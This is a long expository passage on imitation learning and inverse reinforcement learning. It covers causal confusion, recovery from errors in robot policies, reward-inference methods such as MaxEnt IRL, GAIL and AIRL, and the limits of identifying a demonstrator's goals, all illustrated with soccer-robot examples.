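A learner can sometimes predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered, so it can't use the light. Drivers keep the pedal down for a while, so the light in the recordings nearly always goes with braking, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so it has no cue to start braking when a pedestrian steps out.

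*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner mistakes something that accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. For example, a soccer robot that senses its own legs could learn to kick only when its leg is already swinging. That rule would predict most of a striker's kicking movements, but a robot following it would never start a kick.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted unseen expert actions with almost no error. But when the networks had to act on their own, the one given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the other's performance, or never matched it. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted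 the expert's actions more accurately.

They found the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving simulator, where one network received the car's recent path and the other did not:

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

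The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence by themselves, but the network that predicted less well scored better on all three driving measures.

The remedy has two stages. First, a single network learns to act on any subset of its inputs, with a random subset hidden in each training example. Each subset is a hypothesis about which inputs the expert responds to, so ten inputs give 1,024 hypotheses. The second stage tests these hypotheses, either by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the total rewards, or by asking the expert about situations where the hypotheses predict different actions.

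Comparing rewards closed most of the gap on the two control tasks within tens of episodes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. Querying the expert helped on the control tasks but not in the Atari games. On the control tasks, it took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one and tens of thousands on the other. The more successful version therefore relied on the reward, which provided information about the outcome that the recordings lacked. Calinon's robot likewise reached for the dot only after engineers had specified what mattered.

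Later remedies also use extra knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no trial runs, but relies on knowing in advance that the misleading cue is the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. Its examples include cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually did, and robots that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions.

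### Recovery as a test for a goal

One way to test whether a learner has a goal is to see how it recovers from an error. If the ball rolls two metres ahead when a robot stumbles, a robot with the goal of scoring should go after it, while one that has learned only a pattern of actions may finish its swing where the ball used to be. The infants who pulled harder when their hands slipped off Meltzoff's dumbbell behaved as a learner with a goal would.

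If the players in the recordings chase the ball after a stumble, a robot doing the same is little evidence that it has acquired a goal. The same applies to adapting to a flat ball. The strongest evidence would be a robot with the necessary skill recovering from a mishap that the recordings do not contain.

The large robot policies of 2025 and 2026 are mostly *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *Recova* (2026), most of their training data show successful runs from standard starting positions. *FAR* (2026) reports that policies trained on demonstrations tend to repeat their mistakes after a failure.

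*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four policies running on a real robot recovered from a failure without help. The best, π0.5, recovered in 30.8 per cent of cases, followed by Wall-X with 20.5, ACT with 6.5 and SmolVLA with 3.2. The numbers of cases were small, and ACT recovered in only 2 of 31. ACT also fell into repetitive loops in 19 of its attempts at sorting objects by colour, and completed none of them.

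Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *RePO-VLA*. They trained π0.5 on successful demonstrations of ten simulated two-armed tasks, then held its gripper open for about a second just as it tried to grasp something. Its success rate fell from 27.4 to 15.0 per cent in the standard setting, and from 33.6 to 15.4 per cent when the surroundings varied. The averages understate the damage because, in the standard setting, two tasks that the disturbance hardly affected, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, account for four fifths of the remaining successes. The policy never succeeded on five of the other eight tasks after the disturbance.

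Training that included recoveries raised the success rates after the disturbance to 37.0 and 43.0 per cent. Some of this was general improvement, since adding corrections to the training data also raised success without any disturbance, from 27.4 to 44.6 per cent in the standard setting. In tests on real robots that poured water and folded towels, some of the gain may also have been general. With the largest set of recovery data, success rose from 20 to 75 per cent with disturbance and from 35 to 80 per cent without it. Disturbance therefore lowered success by 5 percentage points instead of 15, which, with ten trials per task, is a difference of one trial instead of three.

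Recovery examples alone do not explain the improvement. Liufu and colleagues compared several ways of using them to train a towel-folding robot:

| Training data | Success undisturbed (%) | Success disturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40 | 20 |
| With whole recovery episodes, mistakes included | 0 | not tested |
| With the corrections only | 40 | 20 |
| With four times the recovery data, no progress labels | 20 | 20 |
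| The same data with progress labels | 70 | 70 |

A policy that copies a whole recovery episode copies the mistake as well as the correction. To separate the two, the progress labels mark mistakes with 0 and successful or corrective actions with 1, and the robot always runs with the label set to 1. Setting it to 0 reduced the number of folded towels from 22 in 30 to 14 in 30, so the label influenced the robot's actions but did not fully control them. Labels do not guarantee success, since another method of scoring progress, applied to the same data, succeeded in only 50 per cent of undisturbed trials and 20 per cent of disturbed ones. The best result again came from telling the learner which actions served the outcome. Liufu's team claims recovery only from the kinds of failure it studied, so the robots have not been shown to recover from unfamiliar ones.

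Other groups have focused on collecting better examples. For *EgoRecovery* (2026), people set up failed scenes and recorded themselves fixing them by hand. This produced over ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as steering a robot remotely, and adding the recordings helped robots succeed more often from failed starting positions. In *RaC* (2025), a person who takes over from a struggling robot often returns it to a familiar situation first, so that it learns to try again.

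Returning to a familiar situation is useful, but a robot doesn't need a goal to do it. It could learn to return to positions that are common in its recordings without any information about what those positions are for. A mishap that leaves the task nearer completion would help distinguish this habit from pursuing a goal. If a mishit shot rebounds off the keeper and stops on the goal line, a robot with the goal of scoring should tap it in, while one that only returns to familiar positions might dribble the ball back out for a proper run-up.

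Developers mainly want robots that work, so they have begun to add direct rewards for success to training. The robot policy *π*0.6* (2025) starts from demonstrations and then improves through reinforcement learning on corrections and its own experience. If such a robot tapped the ball in, the demonstrations might be only a small part of the reason, because its later training had rewarded success.

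## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A developer who wants to reward a robot for success first has to define success. In soccer, a goal is easy to define, but much of good play, such as how much risk to take with a pass, is harder to put into numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the same trouble with driving. They could both drive, but neither felt able to write down how to weigh a safe distance against speed or a slight preference for the middle lane. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from demonstrations instead.

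Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, instead of starting with a reward function as ordinary reinforcement learning does. A planner or further reinforcement learning then uses the inferred reward to determine how the learner acts. A soccer robot built this way has a goal written into its software, where an engineer can correct it or copy it to a robot with longer legs. A robot trained only to copy the demonstrated actions may have no such goal in its software.

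The inferred reward is an explicit goal, but it is a hypothesis about the player that can be wrong, because many different rewards fit the same play. Each method therefore needs an assumption about how players choose.

### Rewards that make the player's choices best

The simplest assumption is that the player always makes the best choice. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are consistent with it. Let R be a list of the rewards for being in each situation, and let P_a be a table of the probabilities that action a leads from each situation to each other one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Call the player's choice a₁ in every situation, whatever it happens to be. The total reward he can expect from each situation onwards, V, is the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever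 comes next:

V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. The player's choice is best if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable situations. So for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every situation.

For example, suppose the ball can only be at the player's own end or the opponents' end, and the player has two actions, which send it to one end or the other. If the player always sends it to the opponents' end, the formula reduces to R(opponents' end) ≥ R(own end). This is sensible but uninformative, because it also allows both rewards to be zero, which would make every way of playing equally good.

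Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. The reward should make the player's action better than the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be small, preferably zero in most situations. A weight λ sets how much smallness matters. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the two-ended pitch gets +1 at the opponents' end and −1 at the player's own when λ is below 2, and zero at both ends when λ is above 2. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so whether the robot acquires any goal depends on the λ that the engineer picked.

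Standard methods solve this kind of problem quickly if someone can list the situations and the effects of every action. Ng and Russell also had a version for recorded play, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features such as the ball's distance from the net. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, considers that version an impractical but important first step.

### Matching the player's averages

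Abbeel and Ng found that a robot can do as well as the player without identifying his reward. They too assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a situation and w their weights. For a policy π, let

μ(π) = the expected sum over time of γᵗφ(sₜ)

The vector μ(π) gives the expected discounted amount of each feature that the policy π produces, so the policy's total expected reward under weights w is w·μ(π). If the robot's μ equals the player's, the robot gets the same expected reward as the player under any weights, including the player's unknown ones. If the two vectors differ by at most ε, the expected rewards also differ by at most ε, as long as the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

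The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and measure its features.
2. Find the weights under which the player outscores every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies. A person can pick one, or the robot can pick one at random before each match, with probabilities that bring the robot's averages close to the player's.

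The first test used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. Moves went wrong 30 per cent of the time. The program came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than three methods that copied actions needed. One of these repeated the expert's move in any square where the demonstrations included one, and otherwise moved at random. The other two used a single rule for each region and never reached the expert's level, however many demonstrations they were given. A reward for this grid is a much shorter description than a list of moves, taking 64 numbers rather than 16,384. But the program also had an exact model of how moves worked and could compute the best route for any reward, which the copying methods could not do.

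In the second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them appalling. The car went faster than all the other traffic, and the program had 15 features to work with, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. These are the results for four of the styles:

| Style | Time in collision, person (%) | Time in collision, program (%) | Weight on collisions | Largest lane weight |
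|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.077 | 0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 | 13.3 | 0.234 | 0.058 |
| Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.108 | 0.059 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.009 | 0.813 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of their time in collisions, but only one was trying to hit cars, and the weights reflect this. For the driver who left the verge to hit cars, collisions have the largest weight in the table. For the driver who ignored collisions, they have about a ninetieth of the weight of the middle lane, probably because anyone who stays in that lane at that speed will hit cars, so a preference for the lane already accounts for the crashes. Calinon's program, which looked for whatever stayed the same, had no comparable way to separate an aim from its side effects.

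These results are encouraging, but Abbeel and Ng guarantee only the learner's performance, not the reward weights it infers, and they chose each driving policy by inspection from 30 rounds of the algorithm. Their formula for the number of recordings needed is also very conservative. With 15 features, it gives about 19,000 recordings for 95 per cent confidence that the learner falls short of the expert by at most a tenth of the greatest possible reward, while the driving test used one recording per style.

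### What an 80 per cent preference is worth

Suppose a player in a certain position shoots 80 per cent of the time and passes 20 per cent. If he always makes the best choice, as the condition for an optimal policy assumes, then shooting and passing must be equally good, and we can infer nothing from his shooting four times as often. It seems more natural to conclude that he prefers shooting but sometimes passes.

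Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise by treating better courses of action as exponentially more likely:

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where a path is a whole sequence of situations and actions, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all the ways of matching the player's average features, this one adds no further preference between paths. If the shot and the pass each complete a path, then

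0.8 / 0.2 = exp(R(shot) − R(pass)), so R(shot) − R(pass) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A program can find this gap by trial and correction. With no gap, the model predicts a shot 50 per cent of the time. The player shoots 80 per cent of the time, so the program widens the gap in proportion to the difference, 0.3. It repeats this until the prediction matches the record, which happens when the gap is 1.39.

A player who shoots 99 per cent of the time would have a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, and no finite gap is large enough for a player who always shoots. Under this model, a more consistent choice implies a stronger preference. This can be misleading, because a player may do something every time out of habit and care very little about it.

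How the robot uses the gap is a separate choice. If it picks actions with the probabilities in the model, it shoots 80 per cent of the time, as a clone would. If it picks the action with the highest reward, it always shoots, which is an improvement if the player's passes were lapses. But he may have passed because a teammate was free. In that case, if the recordings do not show teammates, the robot will shoot even when passing would be better.

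Applying the formula to whole paths instead of single actions also changes the probabilities. If there are three equally good routes across a town and two begin on the same road, a model that chooses one junction at a time gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third.

They tested it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which spanned twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The features described types of road, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn, so the program learned what drivers prefer in a road instead of which roads they take. In 53.0 per cent of 7,403 test trips, its most likely route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance driven. The figure was 43.1 per cent for a planner that chose the fastest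 route and 50.8 per cent for the best version of the junction-by-junction model.

In this test the program received each trip's destination. By the definition used here, the destination is the driver's goal, since the driver will take another road to reach it if one is closed. The learned reward covers the driver's preferences along the way. The same model can also estimate an unknown destination, but it needs a list of possible destinations so that it can compare how sensible the route so far would be for each. For example, a taxi heading west is probably not going to the eastern suburbs.

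### Copying the pattern of play without a reward

Inferring a reward takes a lot of computation because most methods have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether a system needs to infer a reward if it only has to act like the demonstrator. They proved that if any reward function is allowed, inferring one and then training on it produces a policy that encounters each situation, and takes each action in it, as often as the demonstrator does. Their method, usually called GAIL, trains a policy to match those frequencies directly.

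It trains two networks against each other. A *discriminator*, D, receives pairs of situations and actions and estimates the probability that each came from the robot and not from the player. The robot's policy changes to make the two harder to tell apart:

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_robot[log D(s, a)] + E_player[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where E is an average over the robot's or the player's pairs, and the last term, with its weight λ, encourages some randomness in the policy. Unlike cloning, GAIL also compares the situations that the robot itself reaches, which discourages the drift behind compounding error.

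On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on the hardest task, making a humanoid with many joints walk, where cloning never got beyond 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward, while cloning needs none.

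When the robot plays exactly like the players, the discriminator cannot tell them apart, and its output is 0.5 for every situation and action. A reward based on this output is the same everywhere, so it does not favour any action or specify a goal. Matching how often the players score is also different from trying to score. If the players score with one shot in ten, a robot that scored with every shot would be easy to tell from them, and further training would make it miss more often.

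### A reward that survives a change

A reward is most useful when the environment changes after training, but an inferred reward may fail then. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attributed this problem to rewards that combine the goal with the means of reaching it. Suppose a robot learns from a good football player whose true reward is for getting the ball into the net. Adding a bonus for every action that brings the ball closer to the net wouldn't change the player's best actions, so the robot cannot tell from his play whether the bonus is part of his reward. But if the bonus is attached to the action itself, such as a particular leg movement, the robot will keep earning it after that movement has stopped bringing the ball closer.

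Their method, AIRL, keeps GAIL's contest between two networks but gives the discriminator a fixed form. D is now the probability that a pair came from the player:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next situation. The function g depends only on the current situation and serves as the reward, while h accounts for the bonuses for progress. Without this division, training ends with f equal to log π(a | s), which for the player who shoots 80 per cent of the time is −0.22 for a shot and −1.61 for a pass. The gap is again 1.39, but this reward only describes what he does. With the division, Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward, apart from a constant, if the true reward depends only on the situation, each action always has the same effect in a given situation, and the situations are sufficiently connected.

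In small artificial worlds of 16 situations, g recovered the true reward. The researchers then changed the effects of the actions and trained new policies. Policies trained on the recovered reward behaved as well as possible, while those trained on a reward that depended on both situations and actions did only slightly better than random.

They then tried two larger changes. In a maze, the agent had learned to go round the left side of a wall, and the researchers then moved the opening to the right. Agents reached the target consistently only when trained with AIRL on a reward based on situations alone. With rewards that included actions, they went back towards the blocked path. In the second test, a four-legged simulated "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Training on the AIRL reward produced a new gait, in which the ant turned to face forwards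 and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy body. Training on the true reward scored much higher, at 315.5.

The ant reached the same outcome with a different gait, as the definition of a goal requires. However, it learned that gait by practising with the damaged body under the inferred reward, which the GAIL policy did not get to do. Practice alone doesn't explain the result, since another method that also inferred a reward and included practice scored about −44. The goal belongs to the reward and further training together, since a policy that stopped learning after the first gait could not have found the second.

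Basing the reward only on the situation, and not on the action taken, can also do harm. On a simulated running task with no change of environment, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. In soccer, a reward based only on the situation could not penalise a handball unless the description of the situation recorded it.

### A shorter pitch and a weaker leg

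Suppose the soccer robot learned on a pitch 105 metres long and now has to play on one of 70 metres. If its sensors measure distance from its own goal line, a clone that learned to shoot from the 85-metre mark will carry the ball past the new goal and out of play. Inverse reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent this, because a reward for getting the ball to the 105-metre mark would have the same effect. A reward for getting the ball between the posts would transfer, but so might a clone whose sensors measured the distance to the posts. On a resized pitch, the choice of features can matter more than the choice of method. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi program could handle a new town because its rewards depended on the kind of road, while the rewards in Abbeel and Ng's grid were tied to fixed regions and would have stayed there if the prizes had moved.

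A weakened leg motor shows the difference between the methods more clearly. In an invented example, a shot from the player's favourite position scores 30 per cent of the time, and a pass leads to a goal 20 per cent of the time. A weak motor lowers these chances to 10 and 18 per cent. The player in the recordings, whose legs are fine, shoots 80 per cent of the time. If he values goals, the 10-point difference in the chance of scoring accounts for his gap of 1.39, so a goal is worth 13.9. With the weak motor, a shot is 8 points less likely than a pass to lead to a goal, so the gap becomes −1.11 and the exponential model predicts that he would shoot only 25 per cent of the time.

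| Robot | Shots, strong leg (%) | Shots, weak leg (%) | Chance of a goal, weak leg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 80 | 80 | 11.6 |
| Best action, reward for shooting | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Best action, reward for goals, unaware of the weakness | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Best action, reward for goals, aware of the weakness | 100 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Player's probabilities, reward for goals, aware of the weakness | 80 | 25 | 16.0 |

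The clone does badly, but better than two of the robots that have an explicit reward. One of these has the wrong reward, since the recordings alone fit both a reward for shots and a reward for goals. The other has the right reward but an outdated model of its own leg. Both consistently act on their errors, while the clone still passes now and then because the player did. To gain from reward inference, the robot needs a reward attached to the right outcome and either an accurate model of its body or the chance to practise with it. Parr lists reuse on different hardware among the main uses of inverse reinforcement learning, and the weak leg is in effect different hardware.

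### Habits, scores and words

The exponential model treats departures from the best action as random, but people often make the same departure every time. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who walks either to work, in the southeast, or to a grocery shop, in the northeast. Two routes to the shop are equally short, and the person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If the person sets off east, a program that has learned their habits can infer that they are going to work, while one that assumes only efficient walking cannot determine which destination is more likely.

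Their system learns a separate policy for each possible goal, by cloning, GAIL or AIRL, from demonstrations already sorted by goal. It then observes part of a new journey and picks the goal whose policy most closely matches the actions so far. On a small grid where the agent had systematic preferences of this kind, all three versions scored close to 1 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, while a rival system that had learned each goal's best policy from rewards scored between 0.3 and 0.5. With a simulated robot arm whose movements were noisy, the new system scored up to 0.4 higher than the rival, but without the noise it did no better and sometimes slightly worse.

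Learning a reward first gave no clear advantage here. After 30 per cent of the journey in one set of grid tests with four possible goals, the cloning version scored 1.0 and the AIRL version scored 0.80. A clone can therefore help to recognise a goal even if it has no goal itself. But the researchers supplied the list of goals and the sorted examples, so the system had to choose among known goals rather than discover one.

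Scoring each attempt also avoids the need to assume that the demonstrator is nearly perfect. Parr compares this to watching Olympic skaters and seeing only the judges' final scores. If each score is a weighted sum of features of the performance, ordinary regression recovers the weights, and poor performances are as informative as good ones. In soccer, a coach could score whole matches without explaining individual passes. The inferred reward would then describe what the coach values, which may not be what the players were trying to do.

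Reward inference is harder to apply to a language model's training text. A pretrained model already assigns a probability to every possible next word, and under the exponential model the logarithm of that probability can serve as a reward. If a match report continues with "shoots" four times as often as with "passes", their rewards again differ by ln 4. Maximising this reward would make the model choose the most likely words, regardless of what the writer hoped to achieve with them.

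Rewarding situations alone, which worked for the ant, doesn't help with text. The situation is the text so far, including the latest word, so a reward for situations can favour any word that a reward for actions could. Fu and colleagues' proof also requires every situation to be connected to every other through situations that share a predecessor. A text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last word, so most texts are not connected in this way. To infer what the writer of a begging letter wanted, a program would need more than the letter's wording, such as a record of what the writer did after the money came or didn't.

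## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Suppose engineers train a soccer robot on only the first halves of one team's matches, and the team happens to attack the east end in all of them. The robot learns to win the ball, get past defenders and shoot, and it often scores in the east net. After the teams change ends at half-time, the robot still attacks the east end, so it takes the ball past its own teammates and shoots at its own goal.

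Suppose a learner watches a football team only in first halves, when the team always attacks the east net. Putting the ball in the east net and putting it in the opponents' net favour the same actions, so every demonstration fits both goals equally well. Another thousand first halves would not show which goal the team is pursuing, but a single second half would, because the teams switch ends and the two goals then favour opposite actions.

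The robot might also pass the tests for having a goal. It might hop if its knee locked, or chase the ball if a shot rebounded, and so keep getting the ball into the east net by new means. A learner can therefore acquire a goal from demonstrations that differs from the demonstrator's. A clone with no goal has the same problem, since it could choose its direction by the compass or by the other team's shirts, much as the cloned driver relied on the brake light.

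A reward function is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind could single it out. A robot that sees only first halves cannot identify the players' reward, however many it sees. How much this matters depends on the robot's task, because some rewards that fit the same play lead to the same behaviour in every situation, while others lead to different behaviour in some situations.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

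A reward of zero everywhere fits any recording. Doubling every reward changes nothing for a player who always takes the best action, since the best action stays the same. In the exponential model, where the odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with its reward, a player who shoots four times as often as he passes would shoot sixteen times as often if his rewards doubled. His share of shots would rise from 80 per cent to about 94 per cent, but it would return to 80 per cent if he also became half as careful. An observer therefore has to know how careful the player is to work out from his choices how much he values each outcome.

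Bonuses for progress, which Fu and colleagues tried to separate from the goal, are harder to detect. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the best actions stay the same if the reward R changes to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and Φ gives each situation any number one likes. This change is called *potential shaping*. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 when the ball is in the opponents' half and 0 otherwise. Moving the ball forward then earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and losing it again costs 5. Because the loss comes one step later, the two together are worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Over a whole match the terms cancel in the same way, apart from −Φ for the opening situation, which no action can change.

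Without the penalty for losing ground, a robot could earn the 4.5 reward repeatedly by carrying the ball back and forth across the halfway line. Ng and his colleagues traced some well-known faults in reward design to bonuses of this sort. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of change is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour the same, except multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant.

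*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared many kinds of data by the ambiguity they leave about the reward. It found that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot will use the reward to choose its best actions in the same environment, but it can become harmful if the environment changes.

Take a spot from which 30 per cent of shots go in, and suppose the league then widens the goals so that 90 per cent do. These three invented rewards give the shot the same average value before the change:

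| Reward for a shot from this spot | Average, old goals | Average, wider goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if it goes in, 0 if it misses | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 whatever happens | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 if it goes in, 0.43 if it misses | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Suppose a robot learns football by watching a keen striker, but acquires a reward for scoring only in goals of the original width. It would shoot just as the striker does at those goals, but would not try to score in wider ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose a reward can depend on what an action leads to, and a new environment changes an action's effects. Then, for any average value we choose, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment.

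This rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a learner would pick a perverse reward. That would depend on the learner's own preferences among rewards. The freedom disappears if the reward may depend only on the situation and the action. However, an engineer who imposes that restriction adds an assumption that isn't in the recordings.

The east-net robot's goal is ambiguous for a simpler reason. The recordings never include a second half, so almost any reward for what happens there fits them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the environment is fixed and the demonstrator follows a version of the exponential model, behaviour determines the reward except for shaping and for situations the demonstrator never meets.

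Recordings of play don't reveal how a player values things he cannot affect, even if those things appear in every recording. No player can affect the weather, for example, so an extra reward for rain would not change his play. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a negative result about variables like this, which the demonstrator cannot influence. Not knowing how players feel about rain is harmless as long as the robot cannot change the weather either.

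### What more data can settle

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much stays open when an observer knows exactly how often a player takes each action in each situation. They assumed a player who follows the exponential model but looks ahead, so that the appeal of an action includes the value of where it leads. With 1,000 situations and 5 actions, the reward consists of 5,000 numbers. The probabilities in each situation have to add up to 1, so the player's choices supply only 4,000 independent facts, and 1,000 numbers remain free. For any values v(s) that one assigns to the 1,000 situations, this reward fits his behaviour:

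R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v(s′) after action a)

where λ says how random his choices are.

Every choice depends on both what an action brings now and what it makes possible later, so different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a striker can shoot, which ends the move, or pass, which leads one time step later to a chance worth V and then ends the move. Let D be the immediate reward of the shot minus that of the pass, and let λ be 1. If an impatient striker with γ = 0.5 shoots 80 per cent of the time, then D − 0.5V = 1.39. He might mildly prefer shooting and place no value on the later chance (D = 1.39, V = 0), or he might value both much more (D = 3.12, V = 3.47). His choices alone can't distinguish these possibilities. But if a patient teammate with the same rewards and γ = 0.9 shoots half the time, then D − 0.9V = 0, and only D = 3.12 and V = 3.47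 satisfy both equations.

Cao and colleagues proved in general that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same reward determines that reward, up to a constant, if they differ in patience or act in environments where actions have different effects, and the difference is large enough in a precise sense. A dry pitch and a waterlogged one might differ enough. If the match has a known end, the way a player's choices change as time runs out can also be enough, provided that the reward for each action stays the same throughout, the observer knows the reward at the end, and the player's actions lead to sufficiently varied situations.

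A learner may not need to identify the reward fully. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that a partially identified reward learned in sufficiently different environments will still transfer to new ones.

These results require the observer to know how patient each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens without this knowledge in a small artificial world with two experts. For every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried, some reward matched the experts' behaviour, but about 40 per cent of those rewards did badly on new tasks. In the tests with a full set of experts, only the true discount factors produced a match.

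People may not discount future rewards at a constant rate. For example, someone may plan to start training next month, then prefer to wait another month when the time comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that when demonstrators discount at a non-constant rate, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour in them but different best actions for a robot that discounts at a constant rate. This ambiguity does harm even if the environment stays the same.

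### Telling goals from mistakes

All of these theorems also assume a known rule connecting a player's goals to his actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without that assumption.

They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and blunders. An account of the person is a pair (p, R), and it fits if p(R) equals the observed policy. Any reward at all belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can be defined that produces the observed actions whatever the reward is. Here are four accounts of the same striker:

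| What he wants | How he chooses | What a robot serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sensibly, with some errors | Try to score |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever he wants | Anything, since every action is equally good |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | Perfectly | Copy him |
| No goals | As the sensible planner would for the opposite reward | Keep the ball out of the net |

Each account predicts every kick he makes, on every pitch and in both halves. Watching him in more environments therefore cannot show which account is right, though it does resolve the kind of ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied. Whatever a robot does to serve the striker, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits his behaviour.

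Preferring the simplest account doesn't solve the problem, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits can be run to reproduce the striker's policy, so its description can't be much shorter than that of the policy itself. "He wants nothing and has this policy" adds only a few bits to the policy's description, so it is among the shortest accounts. Two minus signs turn the sensible account into the perverse one in the last row, so those two have almost the same length.

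Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are errors and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to quantify such effects. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and a person may change their mind when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their claim about length is a conjecture. The case of the two minus signs doesn't depend on it, because a tie in length is already a problem there.

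Like any result about description length, this one depends on the language used, and the sensible account could be a single symbol in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward are short in any reasonable language. Anyone who designed a language to favour the sensible account would also need to know beforehand which account was sensible.

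None of this contradicts Russell's argument that training might give an imitator a goal, since a network that had learned a goal and a planner would run the same way whether an observer described it as having wants or habits. The difficulty arises when engineers try to extract the goal without the striker's mistakes, which they must do for the robot to play better than the striker.

### Kasparov and the daughter

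Russell doubted that the result matters in practice. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell found it ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong reports and answers this objection in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*.

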